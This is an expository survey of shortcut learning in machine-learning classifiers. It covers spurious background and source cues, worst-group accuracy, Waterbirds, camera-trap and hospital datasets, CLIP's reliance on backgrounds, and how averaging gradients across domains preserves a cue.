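# Shortcut learning from domain-specific cues, and how multi-domain training strengthens or weakens it

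## Domains, cues and the average loss

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers on its training data, and on new data of the same sort, by relying on something other than what its designers wanted it to recognise. The usual example is an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels) that sorts animals by the landscape behind them, which works well until the landscape changes. Shortcuts often come from the source of the data. A farm, a hospital or a camera leaves traces in every picture it produces, and those traces can correlate with the label. Collecting data from more sources sometimes solves the problem, but it can also create a shortcut that was not present in any single source.

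### Cues, core features and shortcuts

The standard thought experiment comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs where most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network's training error is low because the rule that green means cow and beige means camel gets most of the training pictures right. But the network fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

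A *domain*, which many papers call an *environment*, is a set of data collected under shared conditions, such as one farm, one camera site, one hospital or one published dataset. A *core feature* is a property of the input whose relation to the label holds in every domain. The animal's shape is probably one here. A *cue*, which most of the literature calls a *spurious feature*, is a property, such as the background, that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines this more exactly by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but once the model is in use, it carries no such information. This extra information in training partly explains why models use cues. If the animal is a blur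 in the distance, its shape reveals little about the label, and the grass around it improves the guess.

The data alone don't determine which properties are core, so someone has to decide which attributes should matter. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that if the task were to sort pictures of birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Purely statistical definitions run into this problem. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for cues in text classifiers, counts a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. A cow's shape meets this definition just as the grass does.

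A cue is a property of the data, while a *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a cue. The rule works on data like the training data but fails when the cue's relation to the label changes. *UNMASK* also distinguishes the two, since a trained model may exploit only some of the attributes that correlate with the label. Finding grass behind most of the cows therefore proves that a shortcut is available, but not that the model uses it.

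Testing whether a model relies on a cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the predictions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three also work on a test set split off at random from the same data, so that test cannot show which rule a model uses. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) test* uses data whose distribution differs from that of the training data, in this case pictures with the shapes moved. A simple fully connected network that had done very well on the original layout dropped to random guessing on this test, so it had been using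 position. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut from the same pictures, because its design makes it largely insensitive to an object's position.

### Where the name comes from

The umbrella term "shortcut learning" goes back to that 2020 article. Geirhos and colleagues argued that many known failures of neural networks were symptoms of one problem, which researchers had been studying separately as dataset bias, covariate shift, anti-causal learning or the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people questioning it. Comparative psychologists call this *unintended cue learning*, and the article includes a story about rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were smelling the paint.

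Researchers have never agreed on terms for these features. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists content, semantic, causal, intended, stable and invariant features as names for roughly what "core feature" means here, and style, non-causal, non-stable and domain-dependent features as names for the contrasting kind. Steinmann and colleagues add "confounder" to the names for the problem as a whole, and rightly complain that authors usually use these words without defining them.

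### Why average accuracy is not enough

If 95 of 100 cow pictures show cows on grass and 5 show cows on sand, a detector that answers "cow" whenever there is grass and "camel" otherwise gets 95% right overall but misclassifies all 5 cows on sand. A detector that uses shape and is right 94% of the time on either background is much better on sand, but anyone choosing between the two by average accuracy would pick the grass detector.

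The remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each *group*, the set of examples that share both a label and a cue value. Cows and camels on grass and sand make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the group accuracies. It is 0% for the grass detector and 94% for the shape detector.

The gap in real networks is less extreme but still large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which left only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. Its accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group, so checking training accuracy,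 even by group, would not have revealed the problem.

Groups can also be defined without backgrounds. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) grouped chest X-rays by both hospital and diagnosis, which again gives four groups when there are two hospitals. They did this because a model's overall accuracy can stay high while it misses the sick patients at one hospital.

Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if somebody already knows the cue and has labelled it, at least in the test data. It is also unreliable when the rarest group has few examples. If the test set has only five images of cows on sand, one lucky answer raises accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their test set partly for this reason.

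### The pooled loss and the training step

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its weights, written together as w. A *loss* measures how wrong the model is on an example. Let Lₑ(w) be the average loss over the examples of domain e. With d domains, the pooled loss is

L(w) = (1/d) Σₑ Lₑ(w)

where the sum runs over the domains. This is the form that Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, use. *Pooling* means training one model on the combined data of several domains, and the ordinary way to do it is *empirical risk minimisation (ERM)*, which lowers the average loss over all training examples. The two averages coincide when every domain supplies equally many examples. When they differ in size, plain ERM gives a hospital with ten times as many scans ten times the weight, whereas the formula above counts each hospital once.

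The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(w), is a list with one number for each weight. Each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight goes up a little and the others stay put. A negative number therefore means that raising the weight would lower the loss. A training step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η ∇L(w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Because the pooled loss is an average, its gradient is the average of the domains' gradients:

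∇L(w) = (1/d) Σₑ ∇Lₑ(w)

Suppose one weight connects a green background to the answer "cow". Its gradient is −0.6 on the pictures from farm A and −0.2 on those from farm B. The average is −0.4, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1, the step raises the weight by 0.04. Gradients of −1.0 and +0.2 would produce the same step, so averaging can keep a cue that is misleading in one domain.

In practice, each training step estimates the same average from a small random batch of examples. Engineers usually shuffle the data beforehand. Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling because it discards the record of how the data changed from one source to the next. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, but this discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to another.

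### Two kinds of cue

A *within-domain cue* predicts the label inside each domain. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows stand on grass in one environment and 90% in another. The strength of the link varies, but grass would still help a model trained on only one environment predict the label.

A *between-domain cue* predicts nothing within any single domain and becomes predictive only when domains with different label frequencies are pooled. It depends on a *domain-identifying feature*, which is anything in the input that reveals which domain it came from, such as the image texture produced by a hospital's scanner. Every scan from that scanner has the texture, so within the hospital it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Pooling these scans with those from a hospital with less disease makes the texture predictive of the diagnosis.

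Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a real case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was correct for more than 99.9% of the scans from each hospital. The table compares the hospitals with two imaginary farms, each with 100 cows and 100 camels. As in the earlier example, 80% of the cows stand on grass on one farm and 90% on the other. The same percentages of camels stand on sand. The hospital figures are calculated as if a scan's texture always identified its source.

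| Data | Cue | Label frequency where the cue is present | Label frequency where it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm A | Grass | 80% cows | 20% cows |
| Farm B | Grass | 90% cows | 10% cows |
| Both farms pooled | Grass | 85% cows | 15% cows |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai texture | 34.2% pneumonia | No such scans |
| NIH | Mount Sinai texture | No such scans | 1.2% pneumonia |
| Both hospitals pooled | Mount Sinai texture | 34.2% pneumonia | 1.2% pneumonia |

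Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half, so that guessing scores 0.5. The rule scored 0.861 on the pooled test set because about 91% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the scans without pneumonia came from the NIH, so most such pairs were ranked correctly. Within either hospital, all patients tie and the rule scores 0.5.

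Hospital notes show the same pattern in text. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, call it *confounding by provenance*. In their data 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington recorded drug abuse, against 19.8% of those from MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records. They think the gap probably reflects how each site's notes were sampled and not how common drug abuse was there. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, write out what a model does when it has only source-revealing features to go on:

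P(label | text) = Σ P(label | source) × P(source | text)

The sum runs over the sources. Suppose the abbreviations in a note make it 95% likely to come from Washington. The predicted probability of drug abuse is then 0.95 × 41.1% + 0.05 × 19.8%, or about 40%. If the abbreviations point equally strongly to MIMIC, the probability is about 21%. Neither calculation uses anything the note says about drugs. These predictions can become wrong after deployment if the label frequency at a source changes, even if the model still recognises the source perfectly well. Tan and colleagues describe a site that deliberately selected notes mentioning substance abuse for the training set and later sends its ordinary ones. The model would then overestimate abuse at that site.

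Standardising images does not reliably hide their source. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) processed three mammogram datasets identically, passed them through an image network with fixed weights, and trained a linear classifier on its output. The classifier identified the dataset of origin with an average AUC of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect. When they pooled the datasets to train a cancer-screening model, two of the three contributed only abnormal cases, so recognising either source was enough to label its training images correctly.

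Other work makes similar distinctions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes spurious correlations between task labels and domain labels, and *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains* (2022) separates "object-spurious" from "domain-spurious" correlations. *OoD-Bench* (2021) instead classifies differences between two datasets by whether one contains features the other lacks or both share a feature whose correlation with the label changes. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations by their origin. Waterbirds do spend their time on water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of data collection. Both could be within-domain cues.

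This distinction affects what happens when data from a new place is added. Another hospital can create a link between hospital and disease that did not exist before, and equalising the disease rate across hospitals removes that link from the training data. The link between cows and grass was there already, so another farm cannot create it, though a farm where cows stand on sand would weaken it. Equalising the share of cows across farms does not remove this link.

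Whether a cue is within-domain or between-domain depends on what counts as a domain. Zech and colleagues found that networks could also recognise the department within a hospital, and departments can differ considerably in how sick their patients are. Traces of the emergency department are a within-domain cue if each hospital is a domain, but a between-domain cue if each department is.

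## How image classifiers come to rely on backgrounds

An image classifier can recognize a cow in a pasture but miss one on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested Clarifai's commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "no person", but not "cow".

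### Familiar and unfamiliar camera sites

Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues ran a much larger test with images from camera traps. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so all its pictures show nearly the same scene, and no photographer chooses the framing. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, a region small enough for the same species to appear throughout. They trained a classifier on ten sites, tested it on nine others, and used the last one to decide when to stop training. At the ten training sites, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days, so the familiar-site test used new pictures of scenes the classifier had seen in training.

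The classifier was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It sorted pictures into 15 kinds of animal, and got 19.06% wrong at familiar sites and 41.04% wrong at new ones. When each picture was cropped to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Removing most of the scene therefore more than halved the error rate at both familiar and new sites, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high.

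These figures measure the total effect of changing sites on performance, and the background accounts for an unknown share of it. A box around a coyote still contains some of the ground, and a new site can also bring a different camera, different lighting, and animals at other distances and angles. In one sequence, the network mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon.

Some of the reliance may come from a between-domain cue. Every site had its own mix of species, so a network that recognised the site could predict the species fairly well from that alone. Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, and concluded that class frequencies probably did not explain the drop in accuracy. But they compared only the totals. A network could still have learned to associate particular rocks with particular animals, which would not help at sites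 with different rocks.

Adding more training images from the same sites improved accuracy at new sites only slightly. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of each site's training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that the network needed 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new sites as it did with 500 at familiar ones. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, although they expected the gap between familiar and new sites to narrow with far more than ten.

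Animal detection transferred to new sites better than species classification. A detector, which only has to draw a box around each animal, scored about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones on the usual measure of detection quality. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed running a general animal detector first, then a classifier that needs only a small set of labelled images from the new region. The dataset is still in use, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs it with pictures from the Serengeti to test wildlife models on a change of continent.

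### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) set out to change only the backgrounds of pictures in ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs they sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects with a standard algorithm and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. To make each background, they removed the box containing the object and tiled the picture with a strip from outside the box. They avoided filling the hole with a neural network because it might have learned that a gap in a picture of a flower usually contains an insect, and painted one in.

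Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background can leave rough edges and traces of the old scene, which might lower a network's accuracy by themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two sets of pasted pictures. In one, each object gets a random background from its own class, so a dog lands in the surroundings of another dog. In the other, the background comes from a random class. Both sets have the same flaws from cutting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the BG-gap, isolates the effect of the background's class.

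The table gives their results for two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. One was trained on only the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet.

| Test pictures | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
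| BG-gap | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The network trained on nine classes is 20.7 points less accurate on pictures with random backgrounds than on unedited pictures. It loses 6.4 of those points even when the new background suits the object. Without this control, we would overstate the effect of the background by almost half.

The BG-gap can also be misleading. The network trained on all of ImageNet has less than half the other network's gap, but the two are about equally accurate when the background is wrong. The first network's gap is smaller because it gains less from a correct background. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet narrows the gap. Splitting the classes more finely narrowed it by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it.

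The first network still got 43.6% right when the pictures contained no object, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of that accuracy comes from the object's size rather than the scene. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, apparently because the filled-in box revealed the object's size. *Corner Cases* (2025) treats the object's size and position as separate difficulties in such tests.

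Random backgrounds are also a fairly mild test. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the network answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

ImageNet-9 tests what networks learn from ordinary photographs. Waterbirds uses composite pictures for both training and testing, so the experimenter controls how well the background predicts the label. Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds out of a photograph collection that includes an exact outline of each one, then pasted them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (bamboo and broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, as waterbirds, and all other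 species as landbirds. Because every picture is a composite, traces of pasting appear in all four combinations of bird type and background and are less likely to explain differences between them.

The group sizes follow from the 95% rule. The 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds, so about 1,060 are on water. The rest are landbirds, with roughly 3,500 on land and 180 on water.

Given these sizes, the ordinary network's worst group must be either waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The network averaged 97.3% accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but reached only 60.0% on its worst group. Waterbirds on water make up over a fifth of the data, so a 40% error rate there would pull the average below 92%, and the same error rate on landbirds on land would pull it lower still. The three groups other than the worst together average at least 97.7%.

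Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under "ordinary training" depends heavily on the training setup. After one pass through the training data, average accuracy was 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, which is consistent with networks learning the background before the bird. With a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from memorising its training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. It reached 63.7% when Sagawa and colleagues tuned the settings for the worst group. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports 70.8% for ordinary training, with an average of 91.6%. Methods that use group labels get above 90%, but a gain of a few points over "ordinary training" means little without knowing which version was the baseline.

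### CLIP and later models

The networks so far learned from a fixed list of labels and, by current standards, from few pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. It classifies a new picture by checking which of several captions fits best, with no further training for the task. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives its accuracy on all four Waterbirds groups:

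| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP was not trained on the skewed Waterbirds pictures, so it presumably learned the link between water and waterbirds from web data. Its worst-group accuracy is about the same as that of Yadav and colleagues' ordinary network, which was trained on those pictures. CLIP did even worse in *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) when telling spiders from crabs. It recognised only about 42% of the spiders photographed on a beach, below the 50% expected from guessing.

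Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for the same weakness in real photographs. They argued that existing test sets, typically built around ImageNet-trained models, could miss the cues that CLIP picks up from its own data. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal in pictures from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part shows the animals in common surroundings and the other in uncommon ones. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes that the photographs are unedited.

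CLIP models with various designs and training datasets all did notably worse on uncommon backgrounds, while ImageNet-trained models were much less affected. Wang and colleagues argue mathematically that CLIP's way of learning from captions gives no extra protection against relying on such cues. Larger models and cleaner training data did help.

CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds, but it does not reliably show that CLIP uses them more than ImageNet models do. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that the split between easy and hard photographs is based on CLIP's own accuracy. Choosing backgrounds that CLIP handles badly biases the comparison against it, because other models will have different weaknesses. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that reliance on the background is not the only cause of the drop in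 accuracy on the hard photographs. In real photographs, an animal in an unusual place may also be further away or in worse light. In a different kind of test, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers at distinguishing pictures of a class from pictures that contain only something that often accompanies it.

Image editing is a compromise between pasting cut-out objects onto new backgrounds and collecting existing photographs. *Concept Regions Matter* used an editing model to put objects from 33 classes into the same set of surroundings, including water, snow, forest and desert. The editing model may also alter the object, but people who checked the edited pictures rated how well the object was preserved at 4.86 out of 5, according to the paper's supplement.

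In the broadest recent measurement, *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds and scored how badly each pair matched. The score measures how dissimilar the object's class is to the class of whatever the background originally held. To calculate it, they used ten existing classifiers, each of which stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every class. For each classifier, they took one minus the cosine of the angle between the two classes' vectors, then rescaled the results and averaged them over the ten classifiers.

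All 35 models in the study, including CLIP, became less accurate as the mismatch between object and background grew, losing about 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched pairs. The best-matched pairs are also pasted images, so the comparison has much the same control as ImageNet-9. The decline remained after adjusting for the object's size, its placement and visible seams. When the object was removed, six representative models still identified its exact class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 13.3% of the time on average.

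Against some backgrounds, however, objects became easier to recognise as the mismatch grew. These were more often scenes connected with people than natural scenes. The steady decline in recognition also depends on measuring mismatch the way classifiers do. When Bersch and colleagues instead measured it by distances in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, the curve had a different shape.

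They also looked for the point at which the model loses information about the object. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and combines the evidence from them into one summary, which it uses to classify the picture. In some of the errors, many patches indicated the right object but the summary gave a different class, with the right class among its top five in 98.7% of cases. Most of the accuracy lost to mismatched backgrounds came from a simpler failure, in which few patches indicated the right object.

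Chatbots that answer questions about pictures have similar trouble with backgrounds and other misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gathers 124 kinds of spurious correlation, and the best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The test is hard by design because its questions are based on ones that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong. All 15 models are also older than today's leading ones, so the figure doesn't show how often current systems fail.

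### When the background helps

A classifier that ignored backgrounds would lose useful information. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) show a spectacled bear whose face markings are partly hidden, but whose surroundings make it easier to identify. Backgrounds can also mislead, as in their example of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the background suggests a snow leopard.

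A classifier could use both shape and background as evidence. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that 90% of cows stand on grass, and that 90% of camels stand on sand. If shape and background are independent within each class, their odds multiply. A clear view of a cow might favour "cow" by 99 to 1, while sand favours "camel" by 9 to 1. Together they give 11 to 1 for "cow", or about 92%, so the sand does little harm. If the animal is a blur whose shape favours neither answer, grass alone makes "cow" 90% likely, while a classifier that ignored the grass could only guess. On a farm where cows stand on sand, the 9 to 1 odds no longer hold, and the classifier misses the cows whose shapes are blurred.

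Xiao and colleagues found that a network correctly classified about 35% of the unedited pictures in ImageNet-9 but misclassified them once the object was pasted onto a random background. Some of those errors must come from the cutting and pasting, so the share caused by the change of background is probably lower. Training on random backgrounds made the network far less dependent on backgrounds, but also less accurate on unedited photographs.

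In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether models that ignore misleading backgrounds can also use helpful ones. They pasted ten kinds of object onto coloured backgrounds in one dataset and onto real scenes in another. In training, each kind of object usually appeared with its own colour or scene. The background-invariance test broke this pairing but left the objects clear. The object-disambiguation test kept the pairing perfect but degraded the objects with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and snow. Among 170 models for each dataset, those that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.938 for colours and −0.877 for scenes. Several methods meant to make networks ignore cues improved background invariance but worsened object disambiguation.

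Part of this trade-off comes from the design of the tests. In the disambiguation test the background always matches the object, so a network that used only the background could score 100% there but would fail the other test. Outside the laboratory, the background is a less reliable clue to what a blurred animal is. The trade-off can also be reduced. Ying and colleagues trained networks on a mixture that included random backgrounds and pictures with no object, which improved one score and left the other unchanged. The networks that did well on both tests tended to represent object and background separately and to give the background a small weight, much as in the calculation with cows and camels. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) instead proposes locating the object first and only then using its surroundings.

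### Several cues in one picture

In Waterbirds the background is the only planted cue, but real photographs contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars to study two cues at a time. Each picture has a car in the centre, a second object to its right, such as a fireplug or a cow, and a scene behind them, such as an alley or a forest road. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck or van.

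In the training set, the scene matches the car in 95% of the pictures. The second object also matches the car in 95%, independently of the scene, so both match in 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95). Only the scene fails to match in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%. These four combinations occur for each of two types of car, which makes eight groups. The test set has equal numbers of pictures from each group.

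Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy drops from its level on data like the training data when the scene is wrong, when the second object is wrong, and when both are. The third measurement is necessary because testing each cue separately can miss a network's reliance on the two together. For example, a network that takes a majority vote among the car, the scene and the second object answers correctly if only one of the two cues is wrong, because the car and the other cue outvote it. If both cues are wrong, they outvote the car, and the network fails every time. This network would still be right on 99.75% of pictures like the training data.

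Li and colleagues found that real networks did poorly with the two cues together, whether they came from ordinary training or from methods meant to prevent shortcuts. Several of those methods reduced reliance on one cue but increased it on the other. The car itself contains enough information to classify the image. Rubinstein and colleagues masked out everything except the object of interest and reached accuracies as high as 100% on UrbanCars, though some of their tests used the true label to choose the mask.

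Li and colleagues also found an unintended cue in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts. To test whether models relied on the watermark, they stamped the Chinese word for "shortcut" on all the ImageNet validation pictures. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. CLIP's overall accuracy fell by only 4 to 5 points, but its accuracy on cartons also rose, by 12 to 16 points. LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures used to train some CLIP models, also contains watermarked cartons.

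Networks rely on some cues more than others. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on four versions of ImageNet-9, which showed the objects alone, with backgrounds, with watermarks, or with both. They then tested the networks on pictures where the cues no longer matched the labels. Networks trained with only backgrounds as a cue did worst, and those trained with only watermarks did much better. Networks trained with both landed in between, so adding watermarks had reduced their reliance on backgrounds.

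## Why averaging gradients across domains keeps the cue

A network that picks up a cue early in training may never properly learn the core feature. Pooling several domains often fails to prevent this, because the averaged gradient keeps any cue whose correlations with the label do not cancel out across domains.

### Why networks learn the cue first

Whether a network uses a feature depends only partly on how well that feature predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time. The other matched it less often, but they scaled it up to make it more available. With enough scaling, networks relied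 on the less predictive feature far more than the best possible classifier for the same data would. Linear models had little of this bias. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more.

Hermann and colleagues found the same in pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour carried one feature and its size set how available that feature was. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which may be partly why networks learn them so readily.

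An early lead matters because examples the model already classifies confidently and correctly contribute little to the gradient. With the usual two-class loss, an example's contribution is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. For an untrained model, that probability is about 50%. Once a cue has brought it down to 5%, the example contributes a tenth as much, and little gradient is left for learning the animal's shape. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation*. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of it for very wide networks with two classes and two features. When learning one feature affects learning the other, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a small experiment, they shifted two classes of points just far enough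 apart for a straight line to separate them. The network then used only the horizontal axis, and neither longer training nor dropout nor a different optimiser made it use the vertical one.

Networks also pick up cues when the core feature is simple and always predicts the label correctly, which is harder to explain. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found two causes in linear classifiers. The first, *geometric skew*, arises because long training favours the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin, and fitting more examples takes larger weights. Using the cue for most examples and the core feature only for the exceptions therefore takes smaller weights than using the core feature for all of them.

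The second cause, *statistical skew*, starts with the first training step, which changes the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the cue matches the label. Later steps can undo this change, but by then the gradients have shrunk. In the cases Nagarajan and colleagues analysed, the cue's influence relative to the core feature's falls as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 only halves it.

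To isolate this second cause, they made two copies of every image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They repeated the matching copies until there were ten for every contradicting copy. Repeating images does not change the geometry, but networks trained on this unbalanced set relied more on the cue.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) relates how fast a network learns a cue to how many examples share it. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are the separate patterns a network can learn, and each has an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues showed that when most examples share a cue, the patterns that follow the cue have the largest eigenvalues. The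 network learns these patterns first, and they have more influence on its output even after training converges. This can remain true even with methods that limit the margin, so geometric skew is not the whole explanation. Experiments with nonlinear networks, including ResNet-18, gave similar results.

Under some conditions, a stronger cue helps. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the cue matched the answer in training, then tested on sequences where it never did. Among networks with two layers and two attention heads, 23 of 30 reached a perfect score when the cue had matched 90% of the time, and none of 30 did when it had matched half the time and so was useless.

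Their explanation is that once the network has learned the cue, the 90% of examples that fit it contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so most of the gradient comes from the 10% that contradict it. By the end of training, the contradicting examples produced a gradient about 17 times as large, on average, as the others did. Networks with one layer and one head did worse with the stronger cue. Ten of 30 succeeded when it matched half the time, and none did when it matched 90% of the time. These results are weak evidence for leaving cues in real training data, because the networks were tiny, some that succeeded later lost the rule, and on one of the four tasks the deeper networks did worse than the shallow ones. The sum also determined the answer perfectly, whereas an animal's visible shape often doesn't determine the correct label.

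### An example with two domains

A model with only two weights is enough to show what averaging does to a cue. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equally many of each. The core feature c and the background b are also +1 or −1, and each agrees with the label in some share of the pictures. For a given label, the two features go wrong independently of each other. The model computes a score

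s = w_c c + w_b b

and answers "cow" if s is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Its loss on each picture is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when the score is large and has the same sign as the label. Both weights start at 0.

At that point, the gradient on a weight is minus half the average of y times the feature. If the feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, this product is +1 in 95% of the pictures and −1 in the other 5%, so its average is 0.9 and the gradient is −0.45. For a feature that agrees 75% of the time, the gradient is −0.25.

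The core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, and the background agrees 95% of the time in domain A. The table gives three possibilities for domain B. Each domain has the same number of pictures. The last row gives the accuracy in a new domain where the background agrees with the label 5% of the time.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with the label in B | 75% | 40% | 5% |
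| First gradient on the background's weight in A | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| First gradient on the background's weight in B | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.45 |
| Average of the two | −0.35 | −0.175 | 0 |
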